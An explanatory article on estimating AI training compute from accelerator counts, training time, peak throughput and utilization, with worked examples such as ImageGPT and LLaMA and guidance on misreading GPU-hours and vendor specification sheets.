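# Estimating training compute from hardware counts, GPU-hours and utilization

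## The formula and what it needs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty million times AlexNet's training compute.

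Some AI laws use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, partly because a developer can estimate it before building the model (Erben, Negele et al., 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Researchers use the same kind of estimate to track the growth of the field. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) collected figures for 123 notable systems and found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s.

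Developers often leave total training compute out of their papers, and it is hard to measure directly. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, published *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues. It reports that none of the profilers they tried (software tools that record what a chip executes) could reliably count the operations of a full training run. That leaves two ways to estimate the total. One uses how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. The other uses the size of the model and the amount of data.

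### What the chips are computing

A neural network computes an output by combining its input with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Training repeats a cycle over billions or trillions of tokens. In the forward pass, the network computes its predictions. In the backward pass, the training software works back from the errors in those predictions to calculate how much to adjust each parameter and in which direction. It then changes the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch of text.

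Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A basic layer of a network connects every input to every output, with one parameter per connection. To produce an output, the chip multiplies each input by the parameter on its connection and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per token. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million parameters, so it needs about 8.4 million FLOP per token for these operations. Adding a constant to each output and passing the result through a simple nonlinear function takes another 8,192 FLOP by Epoch AI's accounting, about a thousandth as much.

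Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also use compute in their attention step, which compares tokens with one another. Part of that compute grows with the length of the text and does not depend on the number of parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) left this part out of their training estimates in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They reasoned that it is small when the model's width (how many numbers it carries for each token) is much larger than a twelfth of the text length it handles at once. This was true of most of the models they studied.

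Accelerators are chips built for matrix arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Chip vendors generally count that instruction as two FLOP when they advertise a speed, and Epoch AI does the same. Some profilers count it as one, so an estimate that combines their operation counts with a vendor's chip speed can be off by a factor of two.

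### The four factors

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × T × P × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, and T is the time they ran, in seconds. P is the peak throughput, in operations per second, that the vendor specifies for one accelerator in the number format used. U is utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved, averaged over the run.

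N × T gives accelerator-seconds. P is in FLOP per second per accelerator, so N × T × P is in FLOP, and U is a ratio with no unit. Most unit errors involve time, because developers report GPU-hours or GPU-days while chip speeds are per second. An hour is 3,600 seconds and a day is 86,400. "FLOPS" usually means operations per second and "FLOPs" usually means a number of operations, but many papers use them interchangeably. Some older work reports compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

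Without U, the product is an upper limit: the arithmetic the chips would have done at full speed from start to finish. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak operations and does not mention utilization. Taken literally, this method would overstate the compute of a run at 30% to 50% utilization, the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, by a factor of two to three.

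Number format affects only P. A chip runs faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, so it has a different peak for each. But by convention, an operation counts as one FLOP at any precision. The Forum recommends this convention, and the European Commission (2025) requires it in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

The Commission's guidelines give the same formula with different letters, C = N · L · H · U, and add two rules for runs with mixed or changing hardware. If a cluster mixes chip types, the developer averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. Splitting the run also makes sense when utilization changes. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained on Nvidia A100 chips, starts from a peak of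 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s and multiplies it by the utilization observed in each phase, which was 21% in the main pre-training phase, 14% while the model learned to handle long texts and 8% in a later stage. The phases add up to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Applying 21% to the whole run would have overestimated the total.

An estimate must also specify which work T covers, since developing a model usually takes more computing than its final training run. Epoch AI's guide counts the model's pre-training and leaves out the trial runs developers use to settle on a design. The Commission counts more for the most powerful models. Their cumulative total includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discarded, but it also leaves out failed experiments.

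### A worked example: ImageGPT

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a transformer that OpenAI trained in 2020 to generate images pixel by pixel. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the announcement of the project, puts the training of the version named iGPT-L at "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and a V100-day is one such chip running for one day. The figure already combines N and T, so it makes no difference whether 25 chips ran for 100 days or 250 chips for ten. The calculation then goes:

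- 2,500 V100-days × 86,400 seconds per day = 2.16 × 10⁸ V100-seconds
- 2.16 × 10⁸ V100-seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.7 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed
- 2.7 × 10²² FLOP × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Only the first of these inputs came from the developer.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators × time | 2,500 V100-days | OpenAI stated it, as a rounded figure |
| Number format | 16-bit (FP16) | Epoch AI assumed it |
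| Peak throughput | 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s | Nvidia's data sheet, for a V100 in the assumed format |
| Utilization | 0.3 | Epoch AI assumed it |

Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because large models from companies tend to come from teams with engineers who tune the training code, and by 2020 such teams commonly used 16-bit for its speed. For work before 2019, it would have defaulted to 32-bit. It usually guessed a utilization of 30% to 40%, and chose 30% here because the V100 reaches 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s only on its tensor cores, special circuits that run at full speed only when the matrices have suitable dimensions. At 40%, the estimate would have been 1.08 × 10²² FLOP, a third higher.

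Even the stated input is a little uncertain. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues), the paper on the project, mentions 2,048 TPU cores among its computing resources. The figure in "V100-days" may therefore be converted from time on other hardware, which would make the V100's data sheet a less certain guide to P.

### The count from parameters and tokens

The other method, the architecture-based count, ignores the hardware. For a standard language model it has a simple form:

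C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses two of them, for the multiplication and addition described above. The backward pass uses the other four because it needs two matrix multiplications per layer, each taking about as much computation as the single one in the forward pass. The first calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the second calculates how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the previous layer. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, therefore takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should use the number of active parameters. There is also a small disagreement over which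 parameters to count in ordinary models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the later Chinchilla study included them.

According to the ImageGPT paper, iGPT-L has 1.362 billion parameters and trained for a million steps on batches of 128 images, each 1,024 or 2,304 tokens long depending on the resolution. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.1 × 10²¹ or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both are well below the 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP estimated from 2,500 V100-days at 30% utilization, so either utilization was far lower or the V100-days cover more than one such run.

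### Where the methods came from, and which to prefer

Both methods go back to 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used them in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (also known as *AI and Compute*). They counted operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs, the training time, the peak speed and an assumed utilization, usually 0.33. They could use both methods for AlexNet, which had trained for five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. The hardware method gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 33% utilization, and the operation count gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The 2022 guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues adopted both methods and expanded the hardware one from a few lines in an appendix into a procedure that others could follow, with advice on reading data sheets and on what to assume when a paper omits the number format or the chip.

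OpenAI and Epoch AI both prefer the operation count to the hardware method. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database, explains that hardware-based estimates usually require an assumption about utilization, which can make them less accurate. Parameters and tokens, by contrast, are design choices that a developer knows and often publishes. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the operation count more precise, but finds the hardware method useful for a first assessment of which models are near a legal threshold. The 2022 guide recommends using both methods where possible and comparing the results.

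Often only the hardware method is available, for example when a developer publishes GPU-hours but not the parameter count or the size of the training data. It is also the practical choice when a network's design is too complicated, or too thinly described, to add up the operations layer by layer. The Commission used it in one of its examples, an image-generating diffusion model with a billion parameters. The developer's documentation reported 200,000 hours on A100 GPUs. With a peak of 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, that makes about 10²³ FLOP.

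Of the four factors, utilization is the least likely to be published. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, scores them separately on total compute, on training time and hardware hours, and on the type and number of chips. A developer who fully met the last two criteria would have disclosed N, T and the chip type needed to look up P, but neither criterion requires U. When Epoch AI analysed what had driven the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models, too few to include utilization among the causes.

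## What an accelerator-hour counts

Developers often report the number of chips and the time they ran as a single figure, such as OpenAI's 2,500 V100-days for ImageGPT. The usual unit is the accelerator-hour, or GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so a million A100-hours can provide at most about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at that precision. The amount actually used depends on utilization, on what the developer counted as a chip and an hour, and on which work it included.

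### Owned, billed, reserved or computing

Suppose a cloud company owns 30,000 accelerators. A developer rents 10,240 of them for 90 days and reserves them for a training run for 60 of those days. The job runs on 10,000 accelerators, with 240 as spares, and faults stop it for a total of six days. Each of the figures below could be taken for the run's accelerator-hours.

| What is counted | Accelerator-hours | Compared with computing hours |
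|---|---|---|
| Chips the cloud company owns, over the 60 days | 43.2 million | 3.3 times |
| Chips billed to the developer, over the 90 days | 22.1 million | 1.7 times |
| Chips reserved for the run, over the 60 days | 14.7 million | 1.14 times |
| Chips computing, over the 54 days the job ran | 13.0 million | 1 |

The reserved hours and the computing hours can both give the right answer, provided the utilization figure matches. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak while the job was running, their average over all the reserved hours was about 35%. Multiplying the reserved hours by 40% would count the spares and the six lost days as if they had been productive. (A chip that sits waiting for data in the middle of a running job still counts as computing here, because utilization already reflects that kind of waiting.)

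Ownership is the least useful of these quantities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million of those were operating, because installation takes three to six months. The owner is also often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, while Google, which owned around a quarter of the world's total, says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of roughly 300,000 H100s, so an estimate based on ownership would wrongly credit those chips to xAI instead of Anthropic.

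Even a developer's internal records need a category for idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their GPU-hours by type of work and publish the totals. The proposed log has a separate entry for idle compute, which covers spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

### What counts as one chip

Modern accelerators often combine two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, which vendors, software and computing centres may count as either one accelerator or two. The peak speed used in the estimate should be for the same unit, package or die, as the count. Otherwise, the result is usually wrong by a factor of two.

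AMD's MI250X has two dies, and software lists each as a separate device, so a server with four MI250Xs appears to have eight GPUs. AMD's advertised 16-bit peak of 383 × 10¹² FLOP/s is for the whole package, or about 192 × 10¹² per die. Someone who combines the device count from a training log with the speed from the data sheet will get a compute estimate twice as high as it should be. The European supercomputer LUMI, which uses these chips, bills an hour on one die as half a GPU-hour, so a user's bill shows half as many GPU-hours as the device count would suggest.

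Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that joins one CPU to two Blackwell GPUs, and a standard rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. The 16-bit peak is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per superchip and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. Multiplying 72 by the superchip's speed doubles the estimate of the rack's peak, and multiplying 36 by the GPU's speed halves it. Each Blackwell GPU is a package of two dies, though software treats it as one device. Nvidia announced the rack for its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

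Many papers report the number of cores in Google's TPUs instead of the number of chips. The two generations available when OpenAI trained ImageGPT both had two cores per chip, so the 2,048 TPU cores in the ImageGPT paper were 1,024 chips. The number in a TPU product name counts cores for some generations and chips for others. A "v4-4096" has 4,096 cores on 2,048 chips, whereas a "v6e-256" has 256 chips.

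Node-hours and H100-equivalent hours cause confusion less often. Some computing centres report node-hours, and a node is typically a server with eight GPUs, so reading node-hours as GPU-hours makes the total eight times too small. Analysts who combine different chips often convert them to H100-equivalents, usually in proportion to peak speed. A total in H100-equivalent hours has to be multiplied by the H100's peak speed, even if the training ran on other chips.

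### The final run and the whole project

A developer can report its hours precisely but leave out most of the work, such as training small models to test ideas, running training that goes wrong and is abandoned, and evaluating models. The hours may also exclude post-training, the stage after pre-training in which the developer trains the model further to follow instructions or solve problems. Epoch AI's more recent work includes post-training in the "final training run", but its 2022 guide did not, so the phrase needs a definition.

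BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an open collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, was one of the first large projects to publish the difference between its final run and the whole project. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final training run and the rest to intermediate runs, evaluation and other processes. These are shares of carbon, not GPU-hours, but the two should be fairly close because the work ran on one machine with one electricity supply. On that basis, the whole project took about 2.7 times as much computing as the final run.

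Hugging Face, which had coordinated BLOOM, broke down the hours for SmolLM3, a much smaller open model with 3 billion parameters, in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The main pre-training run took 276,480 H100-hours. Experiments on the pre-training recipe took 69,120, experiments for a later training stage took 46,080, and a restart and debugging took another 46,080. The main run was 63% of the 437,760 hours listed, almost exactly the reverse of BLOOM's split.

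The split is less even for Meta's first LLaMA models. *LLaMA* (2023) estimates that developing them took 2,048 A100s for about five months, or roughly 7.5 million GPU-hours. The hours listed for the four final models add up to 1.8 million, about a quarter of that. The larger number is rough, because the paper also estimates that the whole development effort used 2,638 MWh, which corresponds to only 6 million GPU-hours at the power per chip it assumes elsewhere.

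With ratios this different, no standard multiplier works well. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on Meta's translation model for 200 languages, notes that most earlier papers gave the carbon footprint of their largest models and multiplied it by a factor, usually two, to cover everything else. Meta's team instead listed each step that used GPUs, from collecting parallel sentences to evaluation, separately from the final model's 51,968 A100-hours. Measured shares are also easy to misquote. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites Morrison and colleagues as showing that the extra training runs can be at least half of a project's total footprint. Morrison and colleagues' abstract says that development had about 50% of the impact of training, which would make it a third of the two combined.

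At the largest developers, the final run appears to be a much smaller share of R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Estimated share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
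| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total comes from reports about its finances. None of the three published the share for final runs. Denain and Wu calculated it mostly by reversing the hardware formula. They divided each model's estimated FLOP by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%.

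These shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer FLOP. The final run's share of total FLOP is therefore likely to be higher than its share of spending, though probably still less than half at OpenAI.

Whether a count includes experiments can change which of two models appears to have used more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more, since OpenAI's R&D spending on compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Better data may come from the developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier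 labs* proposes that AI labs publish how they divide up their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### When the duration is missing

Some developers state the number of chips but not how long they ran, in which case the best substitute is the training speed. Meta reported that its largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100s. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens take 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days, which comes to 1.02 million GPU-hours. The paper lists almost exactly that many, so its figure includes hardly any time for interruptions and is probably closer to computing hours than to reserved hours.

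Training logs are another source. To compare LLaMA with OPT, an earlier Meta model, the LLaMA team used OPT's public logs to put its training at 34 days on 992 A100s, or about 810,000 GPU-hours. Energy figures can also work if the developer calculated them from the hours. BLOOM's final training used 433 MWh. Dividing by the A100's rated 400 watts gives 1.08 million GPU-hours, or 117 days on the 384 chips that trained it. The same division would give the wrong number of hours if the 433 MWh included cooling and other building overheads, or if it had come from a power meter, because, as *No Language Left Behind* points out, a chip's actual power use varies with how busy it is and probably differs from its rating.

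When none of this is available, an analyst can rearrange the formula and solve for time:

T = C / (N × P × U)

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* infers missing training times from FLOP counts. This is reasonable for estimating energy and carbon, but a duration derived from a FLOP count can't be used to check that count. Its accuracy also depends on the assumed utilization. A run that would take 60 days at 40% utilization would take 80 days at 30%.

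A stated duration can also mislead if the number of chips changed during training. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model it announced in 2022, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 chips for another 336. That makes 8.4 million chip-hours, including some downtime and repeated steps. Multiplying the larger chip count by the full 1,536 hours would give 9.4 million, 12% too many. Meta likewise gave a maximum, not an average, when it wrote that it had trained Llama 3.1 on "up to" 16,000 GPUs.

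The number of chips in use can change because machines fail, a later stage of training needs fewer chips, or new hardware arrives during a long run. Epoch AI considers it possible, with some engineering effort, to add newly bought chips mid-run. When the number changes, duration alone is a poor guide to accelerator-hours, which is why the European Commission's rule is to calculate each period separately.

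### How much of the growth comes from hours

Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold per year since 2018. To find out why, Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each of three factors, using models that were among the top ten by training compute when they came out.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
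| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger clusters, about a third to longer runs and the rest to faster chips. It compared the logarithms of the three growth rates because the factors multiply. Larger clusters and longer runs together multiplied accelerator-hours by about 2.6 each year.

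The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the measured 4.2, because many developers disclose one factor but not another, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, which agrees with the overall trend within the uncertainty. Each factor's share of the growth also depends on which models are included. Among the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth. In the few models with a utilization estimate, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for roughly 7% of the growth if those models are representative.

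Training time may be the first of these factors to stop growing. In a separate analysis of 38 large language models released after 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that started later with better chips and algorithms could get a better model for the same money. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the largest runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep compute growing at the same rate after that, developers would have to add chips faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by spreading a run across several clusters.

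## Peak throughput on the specification sheet

To convert accelerator-hours into FLOP, an analyst needs the chip's peak throughput, the P in the formula. Vendors publish several speeds for every chip. Nvidia's current product page for the H100 lists eight for each of two versions, ranging from 30 × 10¹² to 3,958 × 10¹² operations per second. For most training runs, the right P is half of one of the listed speeds.

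Vendors usually quote speeds in teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), or 10¹² operations per second, and in petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), which are a thousand times larger.

### Deriving a peak figure

Vendors calculate the peak from the chip's design:

P = processing units × operations per unit per cycle × clock frequency

A large Nvidia GPU contains a hundred or more identical processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each can complete a fixed number of operations in every cycle of the chip's clock. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derived the peaks of two Nvidia chips this way. The H100 SXM, the version of the H100 built for large servers, has 132 SMs. Each completes up to 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, at up to 1,830 MHz, or 1.83 billion cycles per second:

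132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10⁶ = 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 989.4 TFLOP/s

The 4,096 operations per cycle come from the tensor cores, the circuits that do the matrix arithmetic. Each SM has four tensor cores, and each core performs 1,024 operations per cycle (512 multiplications and 512 additions).

The same calculation works for the chips before and after the H100. The A100's numbers come from a comparison table in Nvidia's H100 white paper.

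| GPU | SMs | 16-bit FLOP per SM per cycle | Maximum clock | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 1,410 MHz | 312 TFLOP/s |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 4,096 | 1,830 MHz | 989 TFLOP/s |
| GB200, one GPU | 148 | 8,192 | 2,062 MHz | 2,500 TFLOP/s |

Peak throughput grew eightfold from the A100 to the GB200. Each SM does four times as much work per cycle, and more SMs and faster clocks account for the remaining factor of two.

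The clock is the easiest of the three inputs to get wrong, because parts of a chip can have different maximum speeds. The H100's tensor cores reach 1,830 MHz in the formats used for training, but the rest of each SM can reach 1,980 MHz. Using the higher clock would give a peak of 1,070 TFLOP/s, 8% too high. Nvidia has not published a separate tensor-core clock for the GB200. Pedersen and colleagues used the chip's general maximum of 2,062 MHz and got the advertised 2,500 TFLOP/s, so that figure probably assumes the same clock. Both chips reach their peak only at the maximum clock, and chips often run slower under heavy load.

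### Ways to look up the wrong number

Most mistakes with P come from reading the wrong row, column or footnote of a specification sheet. An error in P produces the same percentage error in the compute estimate. The examples below are for an H100 training in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to train language models.

| Mistake | Number used | Correct number | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
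| Using the 16-bit figure "with sparsity" | 1,979 | 989 | 2 times too high |
| Using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit run | 1,979 | 989 | 2 times too high |
| Using the 8-bit figure "with sparsity" | 3,958 | 989 | 4 times too high |
| Using the SXM figure for a PCIe card | 989 | 756 | 1.3 times too high |
| Using the 32-bit figure for the general cores | 67 | 989 | 15 times too low |

**Sparsity.** The H100 data sheet from Nvidia (2023) lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16, twice the derived peak, with the footnote "With sparsity." This feature lets the tensor cores skip multiplications by zero if two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zeros, so the chip can finish a matrix multiplication in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, and calls the result "effective" TFLOPS in its white paper. Developers normally train with dense matrices, which lack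 this pattern of zeros, so an estimate should use the dense peak.

Nvidia's later Blackwell data sheet (2026) lists 5 PFLOP/s in BF16 for each GPU in a GB200, with a footnote that the dense speed is half that, or 2,500 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's web page for the GB200 lists 10 PFLOP/s for a superchip. To get the dense speed per GPU, an analyst has to halve that number twice, once for sparsity and once for the superchip's two GPUs.

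Halving is not always right. The rows for ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic do not include sparsity, so halving them makes P too low. The ratio between speeds with and without sparsity can also differ from two. For a rack of GB300s, the GB200's successor, Nvidia lists 4-bit speeds of 1,440 and 1,080 PFLOP/s, apparently with and without sparsity. Halving 1,440 would give 720, which is a third too low.

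**Number format.** On the tensor cores, each step down to a smaller format doubles the peak. These are the dense figures, in TFLOP/s:

| Format | A100 | H100 SXM | GB200, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit), on general cores | 19.5 | 67 | 80 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 156 | 495 | 1,250 |
| BF16 or FP16 (16-bit) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | – | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| FP4 (4-bit) | – | – | 10,000 |

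Confusing BF16 with FP8 makes the peak wrong by a factor of two, and confusing TF32 with FP8 by a factor of four. The same number can also be the peak for two different formats. On the H100, 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the dense FP8 peak and the BF16 peak with sparsity. The H100's dense BF16 peak is 989 TFLOP/s, but on Nvidia's sheet that number appears in the TF32 row, as the peak with sparsity.

Many papers report only "mixed precision", which usually means that the tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. In that case, the right P is the 16-bit tensor-core peak. Nvidia's white paper lists the same FP16 speed for the A100 whether the chip accumulates in 16 or 32 bits.

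Each SM also has general-purpose cores, which handle work other than matrix multiplication. An H100 SM has 128 of them for 32-bit arithmetic. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so together they do 256 FLOP per cycle, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate. At 1,980 MHz, these cores reach 66.9 TFLOP/s across all 132 SMs, which Nvidia rounds to 67.

A paper that reports "FP32" or "single precision" may therefore be ambiguous. Nvidia advertises that software can use TF32 for single-precision matrix multiplication without code changes. The right P for an H100 could be 67 or 495 TFLOP/s, a more than sevenfold difference, depending on the software's settings.

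Even a 16-bit run does not necessarily use the tensor cores. The A100's general cores reach 78 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 39 in BF16, compared with 312 for its tensor cores in either format.

**Chip variants.** "H100" can mean several products. The SXM module draws up to 700 watts and has a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The PCIe card, which fits a standard expansion slot and draws up to 350 watts, peaks at 756 TFLOP/s. It has fewer SMs (114) and a slower clock, about 1,620 MHz when calculated from its peak. Nvidia's white paper also describes the full chip design, which has 144 SMs, but no H100 product in that paper has all of them enabled. Using 144 in the derivation would overstate the SXM's peak by 9%.

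A reader can make several mistakes at once with a third version, the H100 NVL. The 2023 data sheet lists 3,958 TFLOP/s for it in BF16. That number includes sparsity, covers a pair of cards and was preliminary. Nvidia's current page lists 1,671 TFLOP/s for one card with sparsity, so the dense peak is about 835. Someone who took 3,958 as the dense peak of one card would overestimate P by a factor of 4.7.

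Peak throughput varies less among Blackwell GPUs. Those in a GB200 have a dense BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, while those in the HGX B200, an eight-GPU server platform, have a peak of 2,250. Using the GB200 figure for an HGX B200 overstates peak throughput by 11%.

### When a paper omits the format: Med-BERT

*Med-BERT* describes a model with about 17 million parameters that learns from patients' health records and helps predict disease. According to Epoch AI, its developers trained it on one V100 for one week but did not report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. N and T are therefore known exactly, but Epoch AI warns that the missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

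The factor probably reflects the V100's two 16-bit speeds. Its tensor cores reach 125 TFLOP/s, while a comparison table from Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 30.4 TFLOP/s for its general cores. A week is 604,800 seconds. At an assumed 30% utilization, the run used:

- 604,800 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the tensor cores
- 604,800 × 30.4 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP without them

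If the developers used 32-bit arithmetic, the estimate would fall to 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which widens the range further. The V100 has 5,120 general cores for that format and a maximum clock of 1,530 MHz, so its peak is 15.7 TFLOP/s, an eighth of the tensor-core peak.

Epoch AI normally treats a compute estimate as accurate to within a factor of three if utilization is the only assumed value. Further ambiguity, as in its Med-BERT example, can move an estimate into a lower confidence category, where the margin is a factor of ten.

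### Runs that mix formats

Developers increasingly use several formats in the same run, with fast 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic for some matrix multiplications and 16-bit arithmetic for those that need more precision. No single row of the specification sheet applies to such a run. Pedersen and colleagues instead calculate an effective peak:

P_eff = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

F₁ is the number of operations in one format and P₁ is the chip's peak in that format, and likewise for the others. F₁/P₁ is the shortest time in which the chip could do those operations. The formula therefore divides the total number of operations by the shortest possible total time, which gives the harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by FLOP.

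Suppose a GB200 GPU does 10¹⁸ operations, half in BF16 at 2,500 TFLOP/s and half in FP8 at 5,000. At full speed, the BF16 half takes 200 seconds and the FP8 half takes 100, for a total of 300 seconds and an effective peak of 3,333 TFLOP/s. The ordinary average of the two rates, 3,750, would be 12.5% too high because it doesn't account for the extra time spent on the slower half.

A small share of slow operations can greatly reduce the effective peak. If 80% of the operations run in FP4 at 10,000 TFLOP/s and 20% run in BF16 at 2,500 TFLOP/s, the BF16 operations take half of the time and the effective peak is 6,250 TFLOP/s.

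The European Commission's rule for clusters with different chips uses an ordinary weighted average instead. Both methods are correct for their purpose. The chips in a cluster run in parallel for the same length of time, so their peak throughputs can be added. When a single chip uses different number formats one after another, the total time is the sum of the time spent in each.

Outsiders rarely know how a developer divided the operations between number formats, but the effective peak must lie between the peaks of the slowest and fastest formats used. For an H100 run that used both BF16 and FP8 on its tensor cores, that range is 989 to 1,979 TFLOP/s.

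### Matching utilization to its peak

Utilization depends on which peak is used, even when the chip does the same work. A GB200 GPU that averages 800 TFLOP/s has a utilization of 32% against the BF16 peak, 24% against the effective peak of 3,333 TFLOP/s and 16% against the FP8 peak.

Multiplying each of the three percentages by the peak used to calculate it gives 800 TFLOP/s. Multiplying 32% by the FP8 peak would instead give 1,600 TFLOP/s and double the compute estimate, while multiplying 16% by the BF16 peak would give 400 TFLOP/s and halve it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developers did much of its training in FP8, has two possible utilizations, one for each peak.

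Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect while monitoring about 30 days of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run normally mixed BF16, FP8 and FP4, but the developers switched to BF16 alone during several debugging periods. Each GPU's throughput stayed roughly the same, but the reported utilization rose because the effective peak had fallen. Someone comparing only the utilization percentages could have wrongly concluded that throughput had risen.

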